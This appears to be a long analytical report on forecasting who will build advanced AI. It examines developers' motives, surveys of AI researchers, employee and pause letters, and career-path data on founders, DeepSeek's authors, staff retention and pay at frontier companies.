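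Ideology, unlike money, explains why anyone wanted to build AGI around 2010, when the work paid badly and colleagues laughed at it. Legg and Yudkowsky both came from this ideological milieu, but Yudkowsky now wants governments to forbid building AGI. Because the same ideas produced both the builders and their fiercest opponents, a forecaster who knows that someone holds them can expect him to care about AGI but can't infer much about which side he'll take. The history of eugenics, whatever its moral importance, doesn't help predict that either.

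Desire for control is the easiest motive to document. Musk wanted a majority stake in OpenAI, and his co-founders suspected Altman of wanting the top job for reasons he hadn't explained. At Anthropic, a special class of shares lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. Together with the employees, they can overrule the trust meant to oversee the company's mission. Ordinary shareholders have no say, according to the Los Angeles Times.

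Yet a founder who was sincerely worried about safety would also want control, because otherwise investors could force him to hurry. Whether he lets anyone control him reveals more. In June 2023 Altman said it was important that OpenAI's board could fire him. The board did so in November, but within days he was back and most of its members were on their way out. Perhaps the board deserved to lose, since nearly all the staff had threatened to leave with him. But the safeguard Altman had recommended failed the first time anyone used it, and he benefited. Anthropic has made a real concession by giving outside evaluators access to its work, but they can't remove anybody.

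These motives can coexist in one person, as they seem to in Brockman's journal, and they may matter less with time. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes an OpenAI employee saying that organisations end up hastening AI whatever their original goal was. Which explanation is right hardly matters for forecasting who will build advanced AI, since all of them imply that the people now in front will keep going. It matters much more for forecasting what those people would do if caution meant giving up a lot.

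Anthropic has said that it will extend its delay if its safety work isn't satisfactory by January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company now has to manage Wall Street's expectations as well as its own values. By January its rivals may have released new models, and the index funds will have finished buying. An extension then would be much better evidence of sincere concern than the announcement in November. If pretraining starts on time, outsiders will learn very little, because that would happen whether the safety work had succeeded or the company had lost patience.

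## Surveys and interviews about researchers' motives

People try to build AGI for dozens of reasons, from needing a salary to hoping to bring back the dead. Most of these fall into six kinds, and a forecaster would expect something different from a builder with each kind of reason.

| Kind of motive | Examples | What to expect of the builder |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | The problem is fun; wanting to understand minds or to see an AGI | Goes where the computers and the best colleagues are |
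| Benefit to others | Curing diseases; ending scarcity; making AGI available to everyone | Dislikes long delays, because people die in the meantime |
| Status and belonging | Prestige; heroism; enjoying the company of other AGI researchers | Follows whichever laboratory the field admires |
| Money | A salary; shares; a good pitch to investors | Moves for a better offer |
| Power and protection | Beating another country or company; making sure that a safer group gets there first | Carries on as long as rivals do |
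| Going beyond humanity | Immortality; uploading one's mind; wanting AI to succeed us | Stays even when the work pays badly |

Many people have several of these motives at once, which makes it hard to count how many have each one. Even an accurate count could mislead, because some people who say they are working on AGI are doing ordinary work on narrow AI or making little real effort. If 60 of 100 researchers work mainly for prestige and 40 mainly out of curiosity, but each curious researcher contributes three times as much, then the curious researchers produce two-thirds of the progress (120 units out of 180). A forecaster therefore needs to know both how common each motive is and how much the people who have it achieve.

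### What the large surveys asked

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. The 4,260 people in their analysis make up 4.3% of those invited, and 77% of these respondents worked for universities or research organisations.

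When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing most worried them about AI, 11% described malicious use, 10% misuse and only 3% existential risk. Most (87%) thought that AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks. About half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were much more likely to say that the field should develop AI as quickly as possible.

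These are beliefs, and people with the same belief can have different motives. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable might join a company to get rich before it arrives, or to make it safer.

AI Impacts, for which Grace compared AGI researchers' forecasts in 2015, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median respondent saw a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question, the date was 2098.

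The two surveys' results on how frightened researchers are can both be right, though they seem to disagree. A person can see a 10% chance of extinction and still name misuse as his greatest worry, because he is sure that misuse will happen. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for such probabilities, since it treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. That objection is fair for forecasts of catastrophe, but neither survey's questions show what a frightened researcher will do, since he might quit the field or join a safety team.

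A few surveys came closer to asking what researchers want. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly. If frontier developers recruit mostly from the other 23%, the majority's preference is a poor guide to the motives of the people who will build advanced AI.

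Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked when humanity should build AGI. Safety researchers mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to want AGI sooner. Those who thought humanity should never build it mostly doubted that anyone could simply switch off a badly behaved AI. This pattern fits the unilateralist's curse. However, the correlation doesn't show which view came first, and people who want AGI may have convinced themselves that it is safe. The sample includes at most 18 people from industry.

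*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports on researchers' trust in institutions and their views on governance in 2019, and is now mainly of historical interest. The survey also covered forecasts and immigration preferences. The immigration question was perhaps the most useful for predicting who will build advanced AI, because where a person is willing to live limits which companies she might work for.

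| Survey | Fielded | Sampling frame | Invited | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | September–October 2019 | Authors at two leading AI conferences | 3,030 | 524 (17%) |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints from January 2020 to February 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 (4%) |
| AI Impacts, as reported by Portfolio | December 2024 | Authors at six leading AI venues in 2023 | 19,874 | 1,580 (10% replied) |
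| Field | Published 2025 | Mostly conference authors, with some PhD students, LinkedIn contacts and fellows of a safety programme | 1,090 | 111 (10%) |

Low response rates are a problem only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 authors for AI Impacts in October 2023 and checked for such differences in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. But these checks can't detect people who were never on the mailing list. AI Impacts thinks its latest survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to build its list.

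*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that expert surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. This is a fault in surveys about when advanced AI will arrive, but it may help slightly in forecasting who will build it, because builders are even more optimistic.

### Signers of the pause letter

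In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked only about motives for signing the March 2023 pause letter, which Musk also signed. For a course at MIT, they emailed 143 early signatories, many of them at MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories.

Hardly any of the experts had signed the letter hoping for a six-month pause; most wanted to attract the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The letter had more than 50,000 signatures by then, but treating each one as support for a pause would have misrepresented many of the experts whose names had made it famous.

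The signatories also had theories about why other people were building AI. Phillip Isola of MIT, who had spent a year at OpenAI, blamed competition and "incentives toward power" as well as money. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought the companies feared a winner-take-all contest and didn't trust each other to stop. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, thought personal ambition mattered more. He doubted anyone with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would let a group of ethicists get in the way.

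These are critics' guesses about other people, but they lead to different forecasts. If Kuipers is right, companies should welcome an agreement that binds all of them, but if Perilli is right, the people in charge will resist it because it might deprive them of their place in history.

### Economists who measured motives

Economists have measured scientists' motives more directly, though not in people trying to build AGI.

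In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared the salaries that individual postdoctoral biologists were offered by different employers. He compared offers to the same person because an outstanding biologist may get both a high salary and the freedom to publish, which would hide the tradeoff in a comparison between people. Jobs that let the biologist publish paid less, by a margin that economists usually cite as roughly a fifth to a quarter. Employers could presumably offer less because they knew that scientists would give up money to publish. This is better evidence than a questionnaire, where people can claim to love science without giving up any salary.

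Henry Sauermann and Wesley Cohen came close to weighting motives by contribution. In *What Makes Them Tick?* (2010), they used data on more than 1,700 scientists and engineers with PhDs who did research and development in companies. Those who cared more about intellectual challenge, independence or money applied for more patents, while those who cared more about job security or responsibility tended to apply for fewer. Longer hours also raised output but explained little of the link between motives and output, so motives seem to affect how people work more than how long they work.

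If the same is true in AI, a forecaster should give researchers motivated by curiosity or money more weight than their numbers suggest, and those motivated by a steady job less weight. But people rated their own motives in these data, and patents are a poor measure of progress towards AGI. The result also doesn't show that motives caused the output, since people who are good at research may come to enjoy the challenge.

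In *A Taste for Science?* (2010), Michael Roach and Sauermann surveyed more than 400 PhD students in science and engineering to learn who prefers to work in industry. Those who preferred industry cared less about independence, publishing, peer recognition and basic research, and more about salary and access to resources. The interest in resources probably matters even more in AI, because frontier training runs are so expensive.

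This finding also exposes a problem with surveys of AI researchers, most of which found their respondents through published papers. If people who care little about publishing go to work for companies that publish little, these surveys leave out builders partly because of their motives. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this.

### Interviews inside the companies

Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco who studies the culture of the AI industry, has asked researchers at frontier companies why they are building AI, after hearing what they expect it to do. She described these hour-long, off-the-record conversations to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. Almost all of the researchers had no idea what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old, because they expected so many jobs to disappear. It was not unusual for them to see something like a 10% chance that AI would kill everybody.

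The more common answer was that AI would bring enormous benefits, such as cures for all diseases and lives free of demeaning work. Many also believed that somebody would build superintelligence whatever they did, so they might as well help make it safer and get a stake in it. A smaller number, including some influential people, didn't much mind whether humans stayed in control.

People who want a stake in AI companies want it partly as protection from the technology they are building. Sun describes a fear of a "permanent underclass" of people who own no shares in AI companies when machines take over most work. She accepts that the phrase is partly a joke, but she has heard many young people use it to explain why they wanted a job at an AI company. A friend of hers, a doctoral student at Berkeley, said that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early to take such jobs. A questionnaire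 with a box for "salary" would not separate this motive from an ordinary wish for money.

Sun's interviews are the most direct evidence about builders' motives, but they are hard to weigh. She gives no count of the answers, and some of the interviewees were her friends. Speaking off the record probably made the interviewees franker, but nobody can check what they said. She asked for their reasons after they had discussed the harms, so some may have defended the work instead of explaining what drew them to it. Curiosity, the reason Hinton and Liang Wenfeng gave, isn't among the main answers she describes.

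She also gives a good example of why headcounts mislead. In its early days, DeepMind was running out of money because investors would not back scientists with no business plan. Luke Nosek of the investment firm Founders Fund backed it because he believed AGI was possible and would be one of the coolest inventions ever. In a survey of investors, his motive would have looked negligible.

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes on-the-record interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed with 22 people. Palisade has so far released its interviews with 12 current or former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. His colleague Mary Phuong encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory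 pays her.

Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. Nanda's reason may therefore be common among safety researchers but rare among the engineers who make the models more capable.

Jacob Coxon, one of those engineers, spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports his warning that the industry had not internalised the "civilizational stakes". Yudkowsky would object that this describes builders by what they lack. Coxon's account of what builders say in private is more useful for predicting them. In a post quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears the same people express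 fear. If he is right, the public warnings understate what builders believe, and critics who dismiss the warnings as marketing are wrong. But he had just resigned in protest, and people who agreed with him were probably more likely to confide in him.

### The employees' letter of July 2026

Coxon had also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement in which employees of AI companies say they want governments to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI, in case the world needs them. The statement had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list.

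| Employer | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |

These counts don't show which company's staff are most worried, because the companies differ greatly in size and many Google and Meta employees don't work on AI. The signatories also include recruiters, salespeople and a content producer as well as researchers.

People who sign statements are self-selected. If 400 of a company's 4,000 employees sign one, the other 3,600 may disagree with it, may never have seen it, or may just dislike signing things. The share who agree could therefore be anywhere between 10% and 100%.

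Signing was fairly safe, since Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI had signed too. Some employees may have signed to please their bosses. That motive can't explain the 267 anonymous signatures, so they are probably better evidence of sincere concern.

Seventy signatories added comments, nearly all explaining why they want a way to slow down. Swante Scholz of Google worries that his company is making a catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, calls it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people before anyone knows how to control them. Hardly any of the signatories explain why they build AI. One exception is Xerxes Dotiwalla, also of Google, who writes that he devoted his career to AGI safety because advanced AI could go very well or very badly.

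Scholz and Edwards-Appell still worked for the companies when they signed. One possible explanation comes from Leo Gao of OpenAI, who writes that nobody in the race is willing to stop alone. Sun heard something similar. But a good salary or an absorbing problem would also keep people in their jobs, and few would mention either when signing a statement about human survival.

People who sign the same statement can want different things. Luke Bennett, a manager at Anthropic, thinks there is nothing to lose from slowing down collectively. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. The two would probably disagree about any actual treaty with China.

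### From the average researcher to the builder

The average researcher's views are a better guide to the builders' views on some questions than on others. The two groups seem fairly close on the size of the danger. The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similar, Sun often heard roughly the same figure inside the companies, and Nanda's estimate is at least 10%. The belief that AGI is inevitable also appears common in both groups.

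They look much further apart on dates. AI Impacts' respondents gave 2042, while Michael Tontchev, a safety engineer at Meta, wrote under the employees' letter that superhuman AI was likely within three to ten years. But he wrote 19 months after the survey, and ordinary researchers may have shortened their forecasts in that time. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. Nearly half thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within two years. The sample is small, and Cybernews defined AGI as something much less demanding than doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The gap is therefore probably real but smaller than it looks.

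A survey's overall average would barely change even if frontier developers' staff held very different views from other researchers. If they make up 2% of a sample and put the risk 20 points higher than everyone else, they raise the average by 0.4 points. Separating the answers by employer helps a little. O'Donovan and colleagues found that people in firms were more likely than others to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. Similar shares of people in firms (43%) and academics (47%) said companies should need permission to train on other people's work. But a firm in that survey could be any business that employs an AI researcher, and most such businesses will never train a frontier model.

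The large surveys included no questions about motives, so they provide no average to start from. The economists' results and Sun's interviews suggest that builders care more than the typical researcher about pay and computing power and less about publishing, and that many builders think nothing would change if they alone stopped. This is only a guess, because little of the evidence comes from people who train frontier models. Stern's method could test it, because AI companies compete for the same recruits. A researcher who turns down the larger of two offers shows that she would give up the difference in pay for something else at the company she chose.

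## Career paths of the people who build frontier systems

When people who never answer surveys change jobs, most do so publicly. Records of who worked where therefore cover many builders whom the surveys missed, and can show which companies are gaining experienced staff.

### How career data are made

One way to reconstruct a researcher's career is to put their papers in date order, since papers usually give each author's institution. The hard part is deciding which papers belong to the same person. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, uses software to do this. According to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), OpenAlex lists 19,030 publications under one "Xiaohong Chen", presumably the work of many people. Chinese names are the hardest to tell apart because names written with different characters can look identical in the Latin alphabet. In a test described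 in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026), a matching program made no false matches when it had the characters, but about 5% of its matches were wrong when it had only the Latin spelling.

The software also gives some people several records and others none. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, looked for 900 Chinese and 900 American authors in OpenAlex. They found several records for 87 of the Chinese authors and 54 of the Americans, and no record for 72 of the Chinese authors and 108 of the Americans. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) reports a better result from a hand check of 100 machine-learning authors, with 96 of the records correct, but these people had published between 2003 and 2012, when fewer Chinese researchers appeared at the main conferences.

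Profiles on professional networks such as LinkedIn also cover people who don't publish. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, started from about 535 million employment records and mapped moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. They searched job titles and descriptions for AI terms, and counted a move when a person's next job was at a company with a different parent. A researcher who went from Google Brain to DeepMind wouldn't count as moving, because Alphabet owned both. Li and colleagues also left out moves between companies based in different regions, so their method would miss people who left Google and Meta to start a company in Paris. Many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have the title "member of technical staff", which contains no AI term. The investment firm SignalFire (2026) had to leave Meta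 out of its comparison of AI companies because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division separately.

Company registers are more reliable about dates, which companies must file by law, but they list directors and officers rather than researchers. Musk's incorporation of xAI in Nevada in March 2023 became public months before he announced the company, but the filing listed none of his eleven co-founders.

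### Who left to found what

The table sorts founders by their main job just before they started the company, ignoring internships. It counts Google (including DeepMind), OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier developers, and Meta from 2023, when it released its first Llama model.

| Company | Founders from a frontier developer | Other founders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | None | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman | 0 of 3 |
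| OpenAI, 2015 | Sutskever (Google) | Altman, Blackwell, Brockman, Cheung, Karpathy, Kingma, Musk, Schulman, Vagata, Zaremba | 1 of 11 |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei, Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish, Olah (OpenAI) | None | 7 of 7 |
| Mistral, 2023 | Mensch (DeepMind); Lacroix, Lample (Meta) | None | 3 of 3 |
| xAI, 2023 | Babuschkin, Kroiss, Pohlen, Zhang (DeepMind); Dai, Szegedy, Wu (Google); Kosic (OpenAI) | Ba, Musk, Nordeen, Yang | 8 of 12 |
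| Reflection AI, 2024 | Antonoglou, Laskin (DeepMind) | None | 2 of 2 |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Levy, Sutskever (OpenAI) | Gross | 2 of 3 |
| Periodic Labs, 2025 | Cubuk (DeepMind); Fedus (OpenAI) | None | 2 of 2 |
| Thinking Machines, 2025 | Metz, Murati, Tulloch, Weng, Zoph (OpenAI); Schulman (Anthropic) | None | 6 of 6 |
| Discovery Loop, 2026 | Dean, Ghemawat, Le, Vinyals (Google DeepMind) | None | 4 of 4 |
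| Ineffable Intelligence, 2026 | Silver (DeepMind) | None | 1 of 1 |

Only one of the 14 founders before 2021 came from a frontier developer, but 35 of the 40 since then did (88%). Of those 35, 16 came from Google or DeepMind, 16 from OpenAI, two from Meta and one from Anthropic. The counts depend a little on who is called a founder. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) also counts Ben Mann, another former OpenAI engineer, as a founder of Anthropic, which would mean that all eight of its founders came from a frontier developer.

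The change probably happened because by 2021 a few companies employed nearly everyone who had trained a very large model, and investors would pay for that experience. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence in its first funding round.

The forty founders are weaker evidence than forty independent cases would be, because people leave in groups. When seven colleagues leave OpenAI together, that is closer to one decision than seven. The table also omits forgotten failures and doesn't show how often such companies succeed. Of the nine companies founded since 2021, only Anthropic was one of the three leading American developers in late 2026. So a new contender in the West will probably have founders from a frontier developer, but any given company with such founders will probably not become a leader.

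Watching for people who resign from OpenAI or Google is a poor way to forecast who will build frontier systems in China. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists DeepSeek and Moonshot alongside Anthropic, Mistral and xAI among the developers founded between 2021 and 2023. A forecaster using this method would have missed both Chinese companies, because DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng came from a hedge fund and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin had done his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University.

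### DeepSeek's authors

In a Hoover Institution study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex to trace the careers of the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers. They found institutional affiliations for 201, of whom 111 (55%) had only ever had ties to Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24%) had been affiliated with an American institution at some point, 31 of them for just a year. Zegart and Johnston concluded that China can now train frontier researchers without American help.

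The conclusion is probably right, but many of the individual records look wrong. They show Liang Wenfeng moving back and forth between China and the United States, but College Towns, a website about universities, reports that he earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University. They list Minghua Zhang as a long-term resident of the United States with more than ten years at Stony Brook University, but this may be a climate scientist of the same name who has long taught there. They also place 30 of the 201 authors outside China in 2025, some at places like Boston Children's Hospital, which seems unlikely for people who had just written papers for a company in Hangzhou.

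A false match usually gives someone foreign ties he doesn't have, so the true home-grown share may well be higher than 55%. If a third of the 90 people with foreign ties were false matches, the share would be 141 out of 201, or 70%. But someone who took a master's degree abroad and published nothing there is wrongly counted as home-grown, which inflates the share.

Zegart and Johnston also argue that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than the press had said. The 31 people who worked on all five papers had a median of 501 citations, compared with 338 for the people credited on OpenAI's o1 report. But this compares DeepSeek's core team with OpenAI's full list. The median for all DeepSeek authors was 249, and merged records inflate citation counts. DeepSeek's credits also include people who were not researchers. Of the 156 people credited on the second paper, 31 labelled data and 18 worked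 on business and compliance.

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an update covering seven papers and 356 authors. The share with only Chinese ties was almost unchanged, at 145 of 271 (53.5%). Median citations rose from 249 to 681, partly because other researchers cited DeepSeek's papers so often. That increase resulted from DeepSeek's success, so nobody could have used it to predict that success.

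Author lists are also slow to show who has left. DeepSeek still credits people after they leave, with a mark beside their names. Fuli Luo, one of the core 31, joined Xiaomi in 2025 to work on its MiMo models, but anyone following only DeepSeek's papers could have kept counting her as part of DeepSeek.

### Who stays in the United States

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, examines a sample of authors from NeurIPS 2019, one of the main AI conferences. In that sample, 100 researchers had earned their first degree in China and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions.

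The two studies' findings seem to conflict because the studies started with different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and looked at where they went. Zegart and Johnston started with people who had written papers for DeepSeek, and the Hoover update found that 70% of the internationally mobile ones had ended up in China. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in America and 900 of them stay. If DeepSeek recruits 20 of the 100 who return and works with only two of those who stay, then 91% of its American-trained authors will have returned to China, even though 90% of the whole group stayed in America. Carnegie's figure is therefore the one to use for predicting what a researcher now in America will do.

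Carnegie's figures are suitable for a forecast because they also include the people who didn't move. If 87% remain after six years and the same share stays each year, that yearly share is 0.87^(1/6), or about 97.7%. About 2.3% leave each year, and ten out of every thirteen who leave go to China.

| Where the 100 work | 2019 | 2025 | Yearly chance for someone in the US | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
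| United States | 100 | 87 | 97.7% | 85.0 |
| China | 0 | 10 | 1.8% | 11.5 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 3 | 0.5% | 3.5 |

The forecast for 2026 is that two of the remaining 87 will leave, one or two of them for China. With a sample of 100, the yearly rate of leaving could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.9%. The calculation also assumes that nobody comes back and that the rate is constant, though the pandemic and the visa disputes of those years probably made it vary.

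A forecast of the balance between the two countries would also need to include Chinese researchers who were already in China in 2019. The same sample had roughly 70 of them, but Sheehan and Zhuang didn't follow them. If 2% of the 70 moved to America each year, they would almost offset America's losses. Sheehan and Zhuang also suspect that more of China's best students now stay in China from the start, which the sample can't show.

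One of the ten who went to China was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023. The transition table gives a good idea of where most of these researchers will work, but it gives Yang the same weight as each of the other nine, even though Moonshot is China's strongest developer on the Intelligence Index.

### From universities to companies

Of the 87 who stayed in America, 41 now work for companies, 40 are professors and six are still in training. Many of those in companies were at universities in 2019. Researchers were moving into industry long before then. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, report that 21% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Over the 2010s, companies went from building about a tenth of the largest AI models to building nearly all of them.

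The students went to companies because companies had the computers, which fits Roach and Sauermann's finding that students who prefer industry care more about resources. This makes it very unlikely that a university will build AGI, but it doesn't help forecasters predict which company will.

People usually join frontier AI companies from other technology companies, not from universities. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, lists Anthropic's main sources of recruits as Google, Meta, Stripe (a payments company), Microsoft and Amazon, in that order. Much of the work of building a frontier model is ordinary software engineering at a very large scale, so a study that follows only AI researchers will miss the people who do it.

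### Retention, hiring and pay

SignalFire (2025) measured how many of each company's recruits were still there two years later. The figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Zeki, a British data company, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering and counted how many each company hired for every one it lost. Nolan (2026) published the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

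| Company | Recruits still there after two years (SignalFire) | Implied exits a year | Hires per leaver (Zeki) | Implied exits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 2 | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 | 21% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 | Unknown |

The number of hires per leaver is a misleading measure of loyalty, because a company can raise it just by hiring faster. We can roughly correct for this with Zeki's growth figures. Anthropic's research staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022. A company that starts the year with 100 people, grows by 152 and hires 22 for each one it loses must have lost about seven. The same calculation gives 21 for OpenAI and 27 for DeepMind. Anthropic's staff therefore leave about a quarter as often as DeepMind's, although its ratio of hires to leavers is eleven times as high. Even this probably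 exaggerates the difference, because DeepMind's ratio is from the third quarter of 2026 and its growth rate is an average since 2022. If its growth has slowed to 10% a year, only 10 in 100 are leaving each year.

The two sources roughly agree on Anthropic and OpenAI when both give yearly departure rates, though they looked much further apart before. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each hired two to three engineers for every one they lost, but it counted every kind of engineer.

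Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If 12% to 27% of DeepMind's researchers leave next year and join these companies in the same proportions, Anthropic will gain 30 to 68 researchers for every 1,000 that DeepMind employs.

The way AI staff are divided among companies may change. Li and colleagues ranked companies by how central they were to the movement of AI staff. On average, 72.6% of the American companies in the top tenth were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network of other jobs. If the chance were the same every year, barely half would stay there for two years. This base rate is useful for testing the assumption that today's favourite employer will also be next year's. But the top tenth contained more than 200 companies in 2022, and most of the turnover was presumably near the bottom of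 it, where a handful of moves can change a company's rank, so the average doesn't imply that Google had a one in four chance of dropping out.

Pay is harder to measure because much of the evidence is hearsay. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was competing with Meta for those people, and the figure made Meta look desperate. According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match such offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally able colleagues who hadn't received one, and most of his staff stayed. A year later he had reportedly begun to worry that recruits were coming for the money. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* describes the mockery that followed, since Anthropic is said to pay more than any other AI company.

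Researchers who turned down Meta did not necessarily care more about the mission than about pay, because staying was also a way to get rich. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies went public. Anthropic's shares now trade. If its staff stay once they are free to sell, that will be better evidence of their motives.

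### Meta's recruits and its 2026 models

Meta's latest Llama model disappointed people in the spring of 2025. That June, Meta paid about $14 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new superintelligence laboratory. Ten of the eleven people on Mark Zuckerberg's first list of recruits came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Meta also hired Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence.

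A forecast based on the arrivals would have put Meta back near the frontier within a year or two, while one based on SignalFire's retention figures, where Meta came last of the four, would have had the recruits leaving again. Both were partly right. Several recruits left quickly, some of them for OpenAI, but Meta's Muse Wonder ranked fourth on Arena's overall list in November 2026, about 17 months after the campaign began.

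Career data had modest success here, because Meta was paying for the lead and reached fourth place. Meta also spent enormous sums on chips over the same period, which might have produced most of its recovery even with its existing staff. Both the hiring and the chip purchases came from Zuckerberg's decision to spend whatever it took, so a forecaster who knew about that decision might not have needed to know who was hired.

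### xAI's co-founders and its later releases

xAI's founders left while the company was still releasing models. Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI in 2024, and Christian Szegedy left in February 2025. Igor Babuschkin followed in August 2025, Greg Yang in January 2026, and Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba in February. By then half of the twelve founders had gone, and more followed.

Grok 4 led Artificial Analysis's index when it came out in July 2025, so forecasting from the first two departures that xAI would fall behind would have been a mistake. The later departures look like a better warning, given Grok 4.7's weak result for front-end coding in November 2026.

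Even if xAI has declined, the departures may not be the cause. People often leave because they can see that a company is in trouble. Their departures are then still a useful signal, but keeping them wouldn't have helped. Musk also merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026, and a merger can both drive people out and delay the company's work.

Google is a difficult case for forecasts based on researchers' departures. In August 2026 it lost Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, and three other senior researchers on the same day that Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of DeepMind. Thirteen of the 29 people who wrote the AlphaFold2 paper, on predicting the shapes of proteins, had also left by then. Three months later a Gemini 4 model ranked first on Arena's overall list. But much of the work on Gemini 4 must have taken place before August, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of the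 departures. A fair test would use the models Google releases in 2027.

Lilian Weng, who returned to OpenAI in July 2026, was the fourth of Thinking Machines' six founders to leave within a year.

### People and projects that leave no trace

A secret project would barely show up in any of these data. A government could hire a hundred researchers and tell them to keep their old employer on their profiles, and they would appear not to have changed jobs. The only sign would be many researchers ceasing to publish at once, and researchers now stop publishing for ordinary commercial reasons too. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was holding back some of its generative AI papers for six months. Hoover's method works on DeepSeek because DeepSeek publishes, and would fail on a Chinese company that didn't.

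Even a complete list of moves would not show each person's value. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, provided one measure from biology by studying the colleagues of eminent scientists who died suddenly or young. The colleagues' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. That loss is far smaller than the pay of star AI researchers would suggest. Li and colleagues also found a small effect for companies. After adjusting for workforce size, they found that a company one standard deviation more central to the movement of AI staff was worth about 2.3% more the following year.

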